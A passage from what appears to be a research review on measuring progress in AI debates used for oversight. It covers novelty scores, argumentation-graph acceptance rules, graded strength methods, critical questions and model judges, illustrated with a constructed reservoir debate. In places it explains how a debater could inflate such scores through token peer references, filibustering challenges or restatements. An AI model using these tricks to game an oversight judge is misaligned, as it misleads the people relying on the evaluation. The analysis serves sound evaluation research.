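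Ji measured the novelty of each second-round argument as its distance from the closest first-round material. Over about 61,000 arguments the median was 0.068, where zero means no measurable difference, and only one in twenty scored above 0.347. The median was 0.145 when Ji compared each argument only with the same agent's earlier material, and 0.088 when the comparison was only with the other two agents' arguments. The lower median for the other agents may mean that agents adopted one another's points, but a close match is also more likely with two earlier arguments to compare against than with one.

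A median novelty of 0.068 can't be converted directly into Lai's scores. If novelty is one minus cosine similarity, the median corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.93. But Ji says the calculation follows *ROSCOE*, which rescales similarity to (1 + cos)/2, and in that case the cosine similarity is 0.86. All the arguments about one example discuss the same claim and evidence, so none of them could score as very new. Frias's drug example also suggests that an agent could reverse its conclusion and still get a very low novelty score.

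Ji distinguishes two ways a second round could change a verdict. In evidence expansion, an agent contributes a fact or an independent inference that was missing from the first round. In recalibration, the agents read the same evidence but change how much support they require. Suppose a judge rates the support for each claim from 0 to 1 and accepts anything above 0.6. If the judge lowers the threshold to 0.5, it will accept more well-supported claims and more unsupported ones without any new evidence.

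Ji concludes that the panel mostly recalibrated. On the RAGTruth dataset, it rejected 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than a single model did but accepted 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones, as expected if it had a higher threshold for accepting claims. Results on other datasets fit this explanation less well. On VitaminC, the panel accepted 18.0 points more of the supported claims and rejected only 1.1 points fewer of the unsupported ones, a smaller loss than a lower threshold would usually cause for a gain that large. The single model was also GPT-5 mini, a different model from the panel's, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the discussion.

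A test that kept the model the same gives clearer support. Ji used an automated search to rewrite the sceptic's instructions, telling it to accept valid paraphrases and to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. On 120 new examples, the panel got seven more right and no more wrong. It had previously abstained on all seven, so it improved by deciding those cases, without any new evidence. However, Ji tested seven alternative sets of instructions, so one could have done this well by chance.

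The earlier arguments were still useful despite the low novelty. On WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when agents could read the previous round and 78.8% when they could not. Reading familiar material may have helped the agents notice something they had overlooked.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a theorem that fits both findings. Let Y be the right answer, X the evidence that every agent has, and H the transcript. If no agent privately knows anything that says more about Y than X already does, then

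I(Y; H | X) = 0,

which means that an ideal reader who has X learns nothing more about Y from the transcript. The agents can only write messages based on X and chance, and processing evidence can't add information to it. A real reader may still benefit, in the way that a student benefits from a proof that adds nothing to the axioms.

Agents need different evidence to gain information from a debate, but having it doesn't guarantee a gain. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among the agents, their debates scored worse than random guessing on four-choice questions.

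Because the judge of the reservoir debate starts without the reservoir data, turns B1, A3 and B3 each give the judge new information.

The other number from Ji's study is harder to interpret. In a sample of 3,000 written explanations from the panel, a measure called informativeness had a correlation of −0.21 with correctness. Ji suggests that new material appeared more often on difficult examples. But as Golovneva and colleagues define it, informativeness is high when the reasoning stays close to the source text and covers much of it. By that definition, explanations that made fuller use of the source text were wrong slightly more often. The correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in correctness.

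### Counting shared words and names

Some measures of novelty and engagement don't need embeddings. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three fairly small models discuss how world events would affect US inflation, and varied which of the others' messages they could read. One measure, argument diversity, compares the words in each pair of responses:

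1 − (number of words in both) / (number of words in either),

ignoring words of one or two letters, and averages the result over all pairs. The peer-reference rate is the share of turns that name another agent and contain "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support".

Word diversity was highest, at 0.72, when the models never saw one another's messages, and was between 0.64 and 0.66 in the three forms of debate. This is expected, because replying to an argument usually means reusing some of its words. A designer who tried to maximise word diversity would therefore choose a setup in which the models don't debate.

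The measure also reflects differences in wording rather than content. "The treatment killed the algae" and "dosing wiped out algal growth" make the same claim but share no words, so their diversity is 1. "The second reservoir is not a fair comparison" and "the second reservoir is still a fair comparison" contradict each other, but they share five of their seven distinct words (ignoring "the" and "a"), so their diversity is only 0.29. Embeddings should handle the first pair much better, but they have similar trouble with the second.

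The peer-reference rate was 32% when agents could read messages from the current round and 28% when they had to wait for the next one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the reservoir debate, the rate is zero. A3 and B3 answer the other side directly, but neither names the opponent. System A could have been credited with a peer reference on every turn by writing "I disagree with System B" and then repeating A1.

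### Irrelevant novelty and useful repetition

Suppose System A had said in A2 that the treatment cost twice as much as last year's. The claim is new, so its prior-argument similarity would be low, but it has no bearing on what caused the fall. A false claim about the weather in June would also score as new.

He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, address this by giving each sentence a weight for its relevance to the question. The credit for a sentence depends on its weight and on how much similar material came before. In the simplest case, with the method's other settings at 1, a sentence of weight w that has already appeared k times earns

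½ log(1 + w / (1 + kw)).

A fully relevant sentence (w = 1) scores 0.35 the first time it appears, 0.20 the second and 0.14 the third. A new sentence with w = 0.1 scores only 0.05. When He and colleagues added text to chatbot answers, irrelevant text raised the score by 0.03, repeated text by 0.11, and new, relevant text by 5.70.

This is better at finding empty turns, but the weight is a cosine similarity between the sentence and the question, so a remark about the cost of the treatment might get a fairly high weight because it shares a topic with the question. The method also doesn't check facts, and He and colleagues tested it on answers to users' questions, not on debates. In a debate, it would still reduce B3's credit for defending the comparison in A3's words.

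Instructions to be original can also lead debaters away from arguments that matter. Kim and colleagues asked five models for sets of essays with main arguments as varied as possible. A typical model produced only about half of the distinct main arguments that human writers had made on the same questions. Between 40% and 52% of the models' arguments matched none from those writers. Some of these may be good ideas that people missed, but a novelty score doesn't distinguish them from the bad ones.

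Debates sometimes stall. In *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), eight experts read 170 multi-agent debates whose answers had become worse and found a lack of progress in 35% of them. Prior-argument similarity could help find such cases in a large collection if a person then read the high-scoring turns and separated restatements from replies.

Repetition can also help a debate. Michael and colleagues found that judges who reached wrong verdicts had often missed a clear argument from the honest side, and repeating it might have changed their minds. Conceding a point also involves repeating what the other side said. If System A had said in A2 that "the algae would probably have declined about as much without treatment", the claim would have been almost identical to one in B1 and scored close to 1, even though System A would have accepted the right answer by the third turn.

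## Does a turn change the standing of the main claim?

A remark about the cost of the treatment would be new but irrelevant to A1, while B1 and A3 are both relevant to whether A1 should be accepted. To tell such turns apart, a researcher needs a rule for deciding whether the main claim still stands given the attacks made so far.

### Which arguments survive attack

The standard rule comes from abstract argumentation, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. This theory ignores the arguments' content and keeps only a graph of which arguments attack which. Castagna, Mumford and colleagues (2022) give the main definitions in *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. An admissible set is conflict-free and defends all its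 members.

Several sets can meet these conditions, and the most cautious choice among them is the grounded extension. To find it, start with the arguments that nobody attacks, add every argument that these defend, and repeat until nothing changes:

E<sub>0</sub> = ∅, E<sub>k+1</sub> = Γ(E<sub>k</sub>),

where Γ(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. An argument without attackers needs no defence, so it enters at the first step. The arguments in the final set are the accepted ones.

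In the reservoir debate, B1 attacks A1, A3 attacks B1, and B3 attacks A3. A2 and B2 only repeat earlier arguments, so they add nothing to the graph. After all six turns, B3 is accepted first because nothing attacks it. B1 is accepted next because B3 defeats A3, its only attacker. A1 is not accepted because B1 attacks it, so the main claim is rejected.

This result depends on treating B1 as a one-way attack. B1 is an undercut, so A1 doesn't attack it back. But the two arguments also have contradictory conclusions, so another annotator might draw an arrow in each direction. A1 and B1 would then be neither accepted nor refuted after B1, and again after B3. System B would have blocked System A's argument without establishing its own.

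### The relevance test

Researchers who design formal dialogue games, in which rules fix the moves each party can make, use the status of the opening claim to decide whether a move is relevant. In Prakken's *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (2005), every move after the first must attack or surrender to one earlier move by the other side. An attacking move is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out", and it is "out" otherwise. The side defending the opening claim is winning whenever the opening move is in, so the debate always has a current winner, even if nobody concedes. Prakken uses these statuses to define a strong and a weak kind of relevance.

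Parsons, McBurney and colleagues (2007), in *On the relevance of utterances in formal inter-agent dialogues*, compare three tests for a new move:

- R1: the move changes the status of the first argument in the debate.
- R2: the move adds an argument that connects to the first argument.
- R3: the move adds an argument that connects to the last argument added. (Their proofs take this to mean a direct attack on it.)

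The opening move is exempt because it sets the topic. In the debates that Parsons and colleagues study, each move attacks at most one earlier argument, and nobody may make an argument that an earlier one already attacks. Under those rules, every move that passes R1 or R3 also passes R2, but a move can pass R1 and fail R3, or pass R3 and fail R1.

R1 comes closest to measuring progress because it is about whether the turn changed the standing of the claim in dispute. The table shows R1 applied to the reservoir debate.

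| Turn | What it does | A1 afterwards | Passes R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Opens the debate | Accepted | Exempt |
| B1 | Attacks A1 | Rejected | Yes |
| A2 | Repeats A1 | Rejected | No |
| B2 | Repeats B1 | Rejected | No |
| A3 | Attacks B1 | Accepted | Yes |
| B3 | Attacks A3 | Rejected | Yes |

R1 separates the useful turns from the empty ones, and A2 and B2, which total 370 words, get no credit. It also handles B3 better than prior-argument similarity did, because B3 is an attack on A3 in the graph regardless of how many words they share.

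### What the test misses

The main claim has the same status after B3 as after B1, so someone who checked only those two points would miss what A3 and B3 achieved. In A3, System A raised a reasonable objection that might have refuted the comparison with the second reservoir, and System B defeated it in B3. The reader also now knows that the algae in that reservoir began to decline in mid-May.

Counting status changes would give A3 and B3 some credit, but a debater can inflate that count. In Prakken's games, merely asking "why?" changes a claim's status to "out" until its defender gives a reason. Prakken notes that a filibustering player can always challenge the premises of a new argument, and each challenge and each answer would add to the count.

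A second objection to a claim that has already been defeated also fails R1. Suppose System B had used B2 to point out that the laboratory changed its method of counting algae on 1 June. This new and serious objection to A1 would pass R2 but fail R1, because B1 had already defeated A1. A3 and B3 would then fail R1 too, since A1 would stay rejected whatever happened to the comparison. The debate would contain more good arguments than the original, but only B1 would pass R1, compared with three turns in the original.

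Parsons and colleagues point out that in debates that allow only R3 moves, where every turn attacks the one before, the side that speaks last always wins. They also distinguish debates that end because nobody has an argument left against anything in the graph from debates that end because the rules allow no further moves. The reservoir debate ends because its six turns are over. The rejection of A1 is therefore provisional, since System A might have had an answer to the weekly counts.

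Finally, the test works only if someone has already merged repeated arguments. Prakken forbids a player to make the same reply twice to the same target, so System B could not use B2 to repeat B1 against A1. But a player may repeat an argument against a different target, and the repetition becomes a new point in Prakken's graph. Suppose a program treats A2 as a successful rebuttal of B1 because their conclusions conflict, and treats B2 as a reply to A2. A1 would then be accepted after A2 and rejected after B2, so all five turns after the first would pass R1. Programs without a rephrasing relation are prone to this error.

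### Graded strength

Gradual methods replace the verdict of accepted or rejected with a number between 0 and 1. One of the best known is DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016. Every argument begins with a base score b, its strength before anyone has attacked or supported it. The final strengths of its attackers, a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on, combine into

v<sup>−</sup> = 1 − (1 − a<sub>1</sub>)(1 − a<sub>2</sub>)…,

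and those of its supporters combine in the same way into v<sup>+</sup>. With no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding value is 0. The argument's strength is then

b − b(v<sup>−</sup> − v<sup>+</sup>) if v<sup>−</sup> is at least as large as v<sup>+</sup>, and

b + (1 − b)(v<sup>+</sup> − v<sup>−</sup>) otherwise.

Attacks lower an argument's strength from its base score towards 0, and supports raise it towards 1. The calculation starts with the unanswered arguments and works back to the main claim.

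If every argument in the reservoir debate has a base score of 0.5 and we ignore the restatements, A1 starts at 0.5, falls to 0.25 after B1, and stays there through A2 and B2. A3 then cuts the strength of B1 to 0.25, which raises A1 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. B3 cuts A3 to 0.25, so B1 rises to 0.375 and A1 ends at 0.3125.

Unlike the accepted-or-rejected rule, these numbers distinguish the end of the debate from the position after B1, but they change in the wrong direction. A1's strength rises from 0.25 after B1 to 0.3125 after B3, even though System A's only defence has failed. A3 keeps half of its strength after B3 attacks it, so it still weakens B1. By this measure, a debater gains from making an objection even when the other side answers it well.

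Raising B3's base score doesn't solve the problem. If B3 had a base score of 1, it would reduce A3 to zero, which would return B1 to 0.5 and A1 to 0.25. A1 could go no lower, because defeating an attack on B1 can't raise B1 above its base score. To show that the exchange strengthened the comparison, the graph needs a supporting arrow from B3 to B1 as well as the attack on A3. That arrow would be reasonable, since a decline that began in mid-May is further evidence that the algae were falling without treatment. With the arrow added and B3 at its original base score, B1 would rise to 0.625 and A1 would end at 0.1875.

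Each reply in the chain also moves the main claim, A1, less than the one before it. B1 moves A1 by 0.25, A3 moves it by 0.125, and B3 moves it by 0.0625. If the two sides kept answering each other, A1 would settle at one third, regardless of which side had the better arguments. B3 contains the best evidence in the debate but moves A1 least, only because it comes last.

Repetition can inflate a graded score, just as it can sway a judge. If a program wrongly records the restatement A2 as a separate argument in support of A1, then v<sup>−</sup> and v<sup>+</sup> are both 0.5 and A1 returns to its starting strength of 0.5. Five such restatements would raise A1 to 0.73, even though the comparison would still be unanswered.

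### Do model judges follow the structure?

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether models can work out the standing of each argument from the text of a debate, without a graph. They used 19 short online debates and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, for which human annotators had already mapped the attacks and supports between arguments. They gave four models from 2024 the arguments as a numbered list and asked for a ranking from strongest to weakest. They then compared each ranking with one calculated from the graph, using a base score of 0.5 for every argument.

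The calculation used QuAD, a forerunner of DF-QuAD. The two methods agree when an argument has only attackers or only supporters. When it has both, QuAD averages one score based on the attackers and another based on the supporters, which can make the argument's strength jump suddenly. For example, an argument with a base score of 0.5 and one supporter of strength 0.5 has a strength of 0.75, but adding an attacker of strength zero lowers it to 0.625. DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free QuAD") removes this jump.

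With a plain prompt, the average rank correlation between the models and the graph was only 0.11 on the online debates and on the play. With three worked examples of reasoning through the attacks and supports, it rose to 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play. The models did better on short debates. With the same worked examples, the correlation was 0.43 for the act of the play with 11 arguments, and 0.33 and 0.28 for the acts with 39 and 33.

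Sanayei and colleagues also divided the arguments in the online debates into quarters by length. With the plain prompt, the correlation was 0.42 among the shortest arguments, 0.11 in the third quarter and 0.24 among the longest. With the worked examples, it stayed between 0.63 and 0.69. The models' rankings therefore followed the graph less closely among longer arguments when given the plain prompt. This differs from length bias, which is a tendency to rank longer arguments higher.

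The correlations also varied with position in the debate. With the plain prompt, they were 0.18, 0.31, −0.04 and 0.19 from the earliest quarter to the latest. The worked examples raised all four, but the earliest quarter then had the lowest correlation, at 0.41. That is a problem for measuring the standing of the main claim, which usually comes first.

In another test, the experimenters shuffled the arguments without changing the graph and gave them to Llama 3 70B. A judge that had worked out which arguments attacked which should produce much the same ranking. But with the worked examples, the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Some of the drop may be due to the shuffled text being harder to follow, but the model seems to have relied partly on the order of the conversation.

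The correlations could be low even if the models judged well. With equal base scores, the graph gives a careful argument and a feeble one the same strength until somebody responds to them, so a model that ranks the careful one higher will disagree with the graph for a good reason. The graph also produces many ties. In one debate about random breath tests, four of the eight arguments had a strength of exactly 0.5, so a model asked for a strict ranking had no correct order to give them. The results show that a holistic ranking is a poor substitute for the graph calculation, at least with those older models, but they don't show which of the two is the better guide to good argument.

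### Agreement between judges

Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, divide the work differently. Instead of ranking a whole debate, a model scores how strongly each argument attacks each of the others, and a formula turns those scores into a ranking. The strength of an argument is

(1 + β × defence) / (1 + α × attack),

where "attack" adds up the strengths of its attackers, each multiplied by the score for that attack. "Defence" does the same for arguments that attack its attackers. The main experiments set α to 1 and β to 0.6. Because the strengths depend on one another, a program recalculates them until they settle.

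The test of the method used 300 machine-written debates over 50 motions, with six models as judges. In the 250 ten-turn debates, two judges who ranked the arguments directly put 34.5% of the pairs in opposite orders. When the formula computed the rankings from each judge's attack scores, that figure fell to 18.7%. In a debate about police searches, five judges who ranked the arguments directly placed one of them anywhere from 5th to 20th. The formula ranked that argument first for five of the six judges and second for the other.

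Misra and colleagues also gave the judges a definition of the kind of strength that the formula measures and asked for a direct ranking. This did not have the same effect, and disagreement in the ten-turn debates rose to 46.8% of pairs, close to what random rankings would produce.

The improvement is in consistency, not necessarily accuracy, because six judges who misread A3 in the same way would agree perfectly. Some of it may also come from averaging, since a 20-argument debate requires 380 separate attack scores and their random errors partly cancel out. The final rankings had a correlation of about −0.96 with the total attack on each argument, so in these debates ranking the arguments by that total would have given nearly the same order without calculating defence.

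Some evidence suggests that the attack scores are meaningful. On 12 web pages where human editors had paired each point with a counterpoint, the models gave the real counterpoint an average attack score of 0.76 and the other arguments 0.38. But the real counterpoint scored highest only 23% of the time and was among the top five 67% of the time. The scores are therefore useful for ranking many arguments but too uncertain for tracing a single chain such as A1, B1, A3 and B3.

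Misra and colleagues also offer a simple yes-or-no test, which differs from Dung's rule in a way that matters here. They call an argument structurally sufficient if somebody has attacked each of its attackers, whether or not those counterattacks survive. A1 passes this test after B3, because A3 attacked B1, and the defeat of A3 makes no difference. The graded formula does take account of that defeat, but it has the same flaw as DF-QuAD. If every attack in the reservoir debate has a score of 1, A1 has a strength of 0.50 after B1, 1.07 after A3 and 0.63 after B3. (These strengths can exceed 1.)

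### Predicting the outcome of a debate

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) report the best result for a graph method in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. They collected 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of real debates, such as whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case, whether an online discussion changed the original poster's mind, or which side gained more support from a live audience. Their graph method predicted 78.41% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 73.92% for a model that read the arguments as text.

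In this method, a model first writes an argument from each speaker's point of view, and may add reasons of its own, then writes further arguments that support or attack those. The judge that scored 73.92% read these generated arguments instead of the transcript, so the 4.5-point gap does not compare a graph with a judge who reads the debate. The table gives the fairer comparisons.

| Method | Outcomes predicted |
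|---|---|
| Language model reads the transcript | 74.38% |
| Decision model reads the transcript | 76.99% |
| Language model reads the generated arguments | 73.92% |
| Language model reads the graph and all its scores | 75.07% |
| DF-QuAD on the graph, main claim starts at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| DF-QuAD on the graph, main claim starts at the decision model's score | 78.41% |

A decision model returns a probability for a given answer instead of writing text. The full method uses that probability as the main claim's base score, so it starts from predictions that are right 76.99% of the time. Adding the graph raises accuracy by 1.42 percentage points, or 31 more correct answers out of 2,186. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the graph gets only eight more answers right than the language model does by reading the transcript directly.

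Most of the benefit came where the decision model was unsure. When its confidence was at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Han and colleagues' figures imply that this group contained about 1,270 questions, and that the graph added a net 39 correct answers on the remaining 900 or so. The formula also did better than a language model that saw the same graph, scores and starting probability (78.41% against 75.07%), which is a reason to calculate strengths instead of asking a model to estimate them from a graph.

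Adding the second layer of arguments, which replies to the first, raised accuracy from 78.32% to 78.41%, or two more correct answers. In the reservoir debate, A3 and B3 are replies of this kind, and they decide whether the main claim stands. The gain may have been small because the generated replies were poorer than real ones, or because the recorded outcomes depend little on who answered whom, since an audience can reward a speaker whose argument the other side has refuted. In either case, predicting outcomes well is weak evidence that a graph measures progress.

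### Where base scores come from

Researchers have set base scores in several ways. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument 0.5. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* gave 0.5 to the proposals under debate, so that the balance of attacks and supports would decide their strength. It gave the arguments in speeches 0.2, which had given reasonable results in early trials. Han and colleagues had a model rate each argument. The choice has a large effect on the reservoir debate, as the next table shows. In the table, A1 always starts at 0.5, and only the base score of B1, A3 and B3 varies.

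| Base score of the replies | A1 after B1 | A1 after A3 | A1 after B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.420 | 0.416 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.455 | 0.091 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

When the replies have a base score of 1, the strengths match Dung's rule, and A1 falls, recovers fully and falls again. When they have a base score of 0.2, A1 hardly changes after B1, and a reader of the scores would think the last two turns were almost pointless. B3 changes the strength of A1 by 0.004 when the base score is 0.2 and by 0.364 when it is 0.9.

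The parliamentary study found that other base scores made little difference to its conclusions. But three of its five measures don't use base scores at all, and a fourth checks only whether a summary keeps each proposal on the same side of 0.5 as the full debate did, which is coarser than measuring how much one turn achieved. A1's side of 0.5 is stable here too, since it ends below 0.5 in every row of the table. But the 0.5 cut-off gives a different result from Dung's rule. After A3, that rule accepts A1, while DF-QuAD leaves it below 0.5 unless the replies have a base score of 1.

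Rating each argument separately seems better than giving them all the same number, since B3 includes weekly measurements, while A3 has only a plausible mechanism. But separate ratings bring back the weaknesses of model judges, including any preference for long or confident wording. The parliamentary study also suggests that base scores could depend on how often speakers make an argument. That may suit a summary, which should reflect what a parliament spent its time on, but in a measure of progress it would give System A credit for A2.

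The main claim should have a fixed base score, such as 0.5. A probability from a model that has read the whole transcript may help predict the outcome, but it already includes that model's reaction to B3, so it can't be the starting point for measuring what B3 changed. A scorer can calculate the change at each turn twice, once with low base scores for the replies and once with high ones, and trust only the differences between turns that appear both times.

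## Were the right objections raised and answered?

An argument graph contains only the objections that someone raised. In the reservoir debate, neither side asks whether the algae in the treated reservoir were already declining before 1 June, although weekly counts from May would largely settle the question. A scorer who looks only at the six turns as written would miss this gap. Finding it requires an independent sense of what the debaters should have asked, and argumentation theory offers ready-made lists of such questions.

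### Schemes and critical questions

An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of defeasible reasoning, reasoning whose conclusion we can accept until something defeats it. The philosopher Douglas Walton described about thirty schemes in a 1996 book, according to *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998). The standard catalogue, *Argumentation Schemes* by Walton, Reed and Macagno (2008), has about sixty. Each scheme comes with critical questions that test whether an argument of that pattern holds.

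*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives an example of argument from expert opinion: Dr Smith considers sunscreen unnecessary in May, so you don't need it today. You could test this argument by asking several questions. Is Dr Smith an expert in skin care? Do other experts agree? Might Dr Smith be biased? What exactly did Dr Smith say, and does it fit the known evidence about the sun in May? A bad answer to any of these weakens the argument, but it doesn't show that you need sunscreen.

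The lists are attractive to a scorer because they identify likely objections before anyone has read the replies, but they don't guarantee that an argument is sound. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, Lumer argues that many of the schemes are fallacious by the standards of epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. If Lumer is right, a debater could answer every question on the list for an argument that still gives poor support to its conclusion. Becker, in *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, finds the approach easy to teach and use but not fully satisfactory as theory.

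### Who has to produce the evidence?

Godden and Walton (2007) describe the standard account, in which an argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and anyone who disagrees has the burden of proof. Asking a critical question defeats the presumption and moves the burden back to the person who made the argument.

This makes objections very easy to raise. System B could have used B1 only to ask "Might this be a coincidence?", and System A would have owed an answer even though System B had given no reason to suspect one. A stricter view is that a question doesn't require an answer until the asker offers some evidence. In *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, Walton and Godden list the connection between critical questions and the burden of proof as an unsolved problem of the theory.

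One compromise is to treat some of the questions as presumptions and others as exceptions, as Gordon and Walton's Carneades framework (2006) does. In the sunscreen example, a speaker who relies on Dr Smith should be ready to show that Dr Smith is an expert, while a listener who suspects bias should have to say why.

The choice affects a debate's score in two ways. If a bare question is enough, a debater can earn credit by reading out the list, much as Prakken's filibustering player can keep asking "why?". The choice also affects how to score a question that nobody asked. On the standard account, a presumption stands until someone challenges it, so an unasked question doesn't count against the argument. But a score that divides by the number of questions on the list treats an unasked question the same as one that a debater failed to answer. A scorer should therefore record separately whether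 anyone raised a question, whether they gave evidence, and whether the other side answered.

### Coverage in the reservoir debate

A1 fits the scheme of argument from correlation to cause, in which the speaker concludes that one thing causes another because the two go together. (One treatment followed by one fall is a sequence rather than a correlation, but the same doubts apply.) Walton, Reed and Macagno give three critical questions for this scheme.

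| Critical question | Raised by System B | Answered by System A | Reopened | Status after B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there really a correlation? | No | In A1, with the date and the 40% fall | No | Answered |
| Is it more than a coincidence? | In B1, with the 38% fall | In A3, with the channel | In B3, with the decline in mid-May | Open |
| Could a third factor explain both? | In B3 ("Something else") | No | No | Open |

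The last row is a generous reading of System B. "Both" refers to the treatment and the fall, but B3 suggests another cause only for the fall, so a strict annotator would say that nobody raised the question. A spring bloom might explain both, if operators treat a reservoir when its algae peak and the algae would have declined afterward anyway.

The simplest coverage score is the share of applicable questions that have been answered:

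coverage = answered / applicable = 1/3.

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, use this ratio in a proposed format for recording an AI system's reasoning, so that other software can check the record before acting on a conclusion. They multiply the ratio by an F1 score for how well the software identified the argumentation schemes. With an F1 score of 0.9, A1's combined score would be 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30. TRACE is a specification, and they report no experiments with it.

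The ratio is a poor measure of progress when applied turn by turn. It is 1/3 after A1, rises to 2/3 when System A answers the comparison in A3, and falls back to 1/3 after B3. Good objections lower the ratio because it measures how well System A has defended its argument. The share of questions that System B has raised is a better measure. It rises from zero after A1 to 1/3 after B1 and 2/3 after B3, but it does not count System A's answer in A3.

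Counting the changes in the table avoids both problems. B raises a question in turn B1, A answers it in A3, and B reopens it in B3 and raises another. The repetitive turns, A2 and B2, change nothing. The count gives the same result as the relevance test R1 for which turns mattered, but it also records what each turn was about.

"Answered" also needs a precise definition. B3 could count as answering the coincidence question, but in System B's favour. In TRACE, when a formal test covers a critical question, such as a test of whether the evidence can support a causal claim, the result settles the question. Coverage then counts the question as answered even if the argument failed the test, because the failure lowers a different score. By the same logic, B3 would raise A1's coverage to 2/3 while defeating A1. Coverage is therefore easy to misread without the list of answers beside it.

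### Can models find the right questions?

Filling in the table by hand is easy for one argument, but a large study would need software to write the questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, compared two ways to produce them. They filled in the templates from Walton, Reed and Macagno by hand, and prompted language models to write questions about the same political debates. The templates mostly produced questions about how the premises were related. The models produced more questions about evidence, and also requests for speakers to define their terms, which the templates did not cover.

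Their 2025 benchmark combines both methods. It contains 4,976 questions about 220 passages from political debates and online discussions. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question. A question is "useful" if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, and "unhelpful" if it is valid but unlikely to do so. It is "invalid" if it relies on bad reasoning, is unrelated to the passage, introduces new concepts, could apply to any text, or doesn't challenge an argument. The annotators labelled 60.9% of the questions useful, 23.2% unhelpful and 15.9% invalid. Cohen's kappa between two annotators was 0.54 in the last trial round, so even specialists often disagreed about whether an objection was worth making.

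Calvo Figueras and Agerri then had 11 models write three questions for each of 34 test passages. For each question, a program looked for a labelled question that asked for the same information and copied its label. Questions with no match counted as not useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share of useful questions, averaging 56.7% across three ways of matching, and a small DeepSeek model had the lowest, at 41.8%. With the matching method that agreed best with human judgment, GPT-4o came first at 52.9%. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

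Judging the questions was harder than matching them. When a model labeled questions without seeing the reference list, its agreement with the human labels (kappa) never exceeded 0.1. Changing the instructions, adding examples and training models on the task barely helped. New debates have no reference list, so this is a serious problem for scoring them, though the result needs retesting with newer models.

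The benchmark's definition of "invalid" is also a poor fit for oversight debates, where the best objections often bring in facts that the other side left out. Suppose a model read A1 and asked whether algae had declined in nearby untreated reservoirs. The annotators could have marked this question invalid because it introduces a concept that is not in A1, even though the whole debate depends on it. The rule is reasonable for teaching people to read a text critically, which is what Calvo Figueras and Agerri had in mind.

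### The shared task

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same test passages, which thirteen teams entered. The organisers labelled by hand the questions that the program could not match. After this labelling, 67.6% of the winning system's questions counted as useful, compared with 62.7% for the runner-up and 52.9% for the better of two simple baselines.

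*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system. One model wrote eight candidate questions for each passage, four with descriptions of the relevant argumentation schemes and four without. Another model selected the best three. It was instructed to treat a point that appeared in several candidates as probably important and to keep the best version. The winning entry used GPT-4o for both roles.

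In preliminary tests with smaller models, using instructions both with and without schemes produced a larger share of useful questions (62.4%) than using only those without schemes (57.7%) or only those with them (56.5%). Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that three of the top four teams used schemes, but that doing so tended to make the questions more alike. A debate scorer probably shouldn't rely on schemes alone.

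Favero and colleagues' model was only slightly better than chance at selecting useful questions. Of the questions it chose, three from each set of eight candidates, 59.3% were useful, compared with 55.9% for random selection and 93.5% for an ideal selector that could see the labels. The candidates therefore nearly always included three useful questions. Another team had two models debate whether each question was useful and a third decide, which worked less well than asking one model directly.

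### Questioning a model about its own argument

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, use critical questions to score arguments on subjects with no answer key. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas, chosen because no option was clearly better. The test has four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict on the dilemma. The experimenters keep both the reasoning it wrote beforehand and the justification it presented to the reader.
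2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main argumentation scheme in each text, usually from a list of 13, and rewrites that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately score the answers.

The judges score each answer on three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier: whether its claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether they give sufficient grounds for it. Each criterion is met, partly met or not met. The judges then score the defence as a whole on similar criteria and note whether the model kept to a stable position. They don't score the verdict, so two models that reach opposite verdicts can both do well.

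With nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges, Henselmans and colleagues could have collected 7,200 scored defences. They collected only 6,778, mainly because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning and the judges could not read it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4. A defence failed if it received the lowest mark on any criterion other than stability of position, and 18.2% did.

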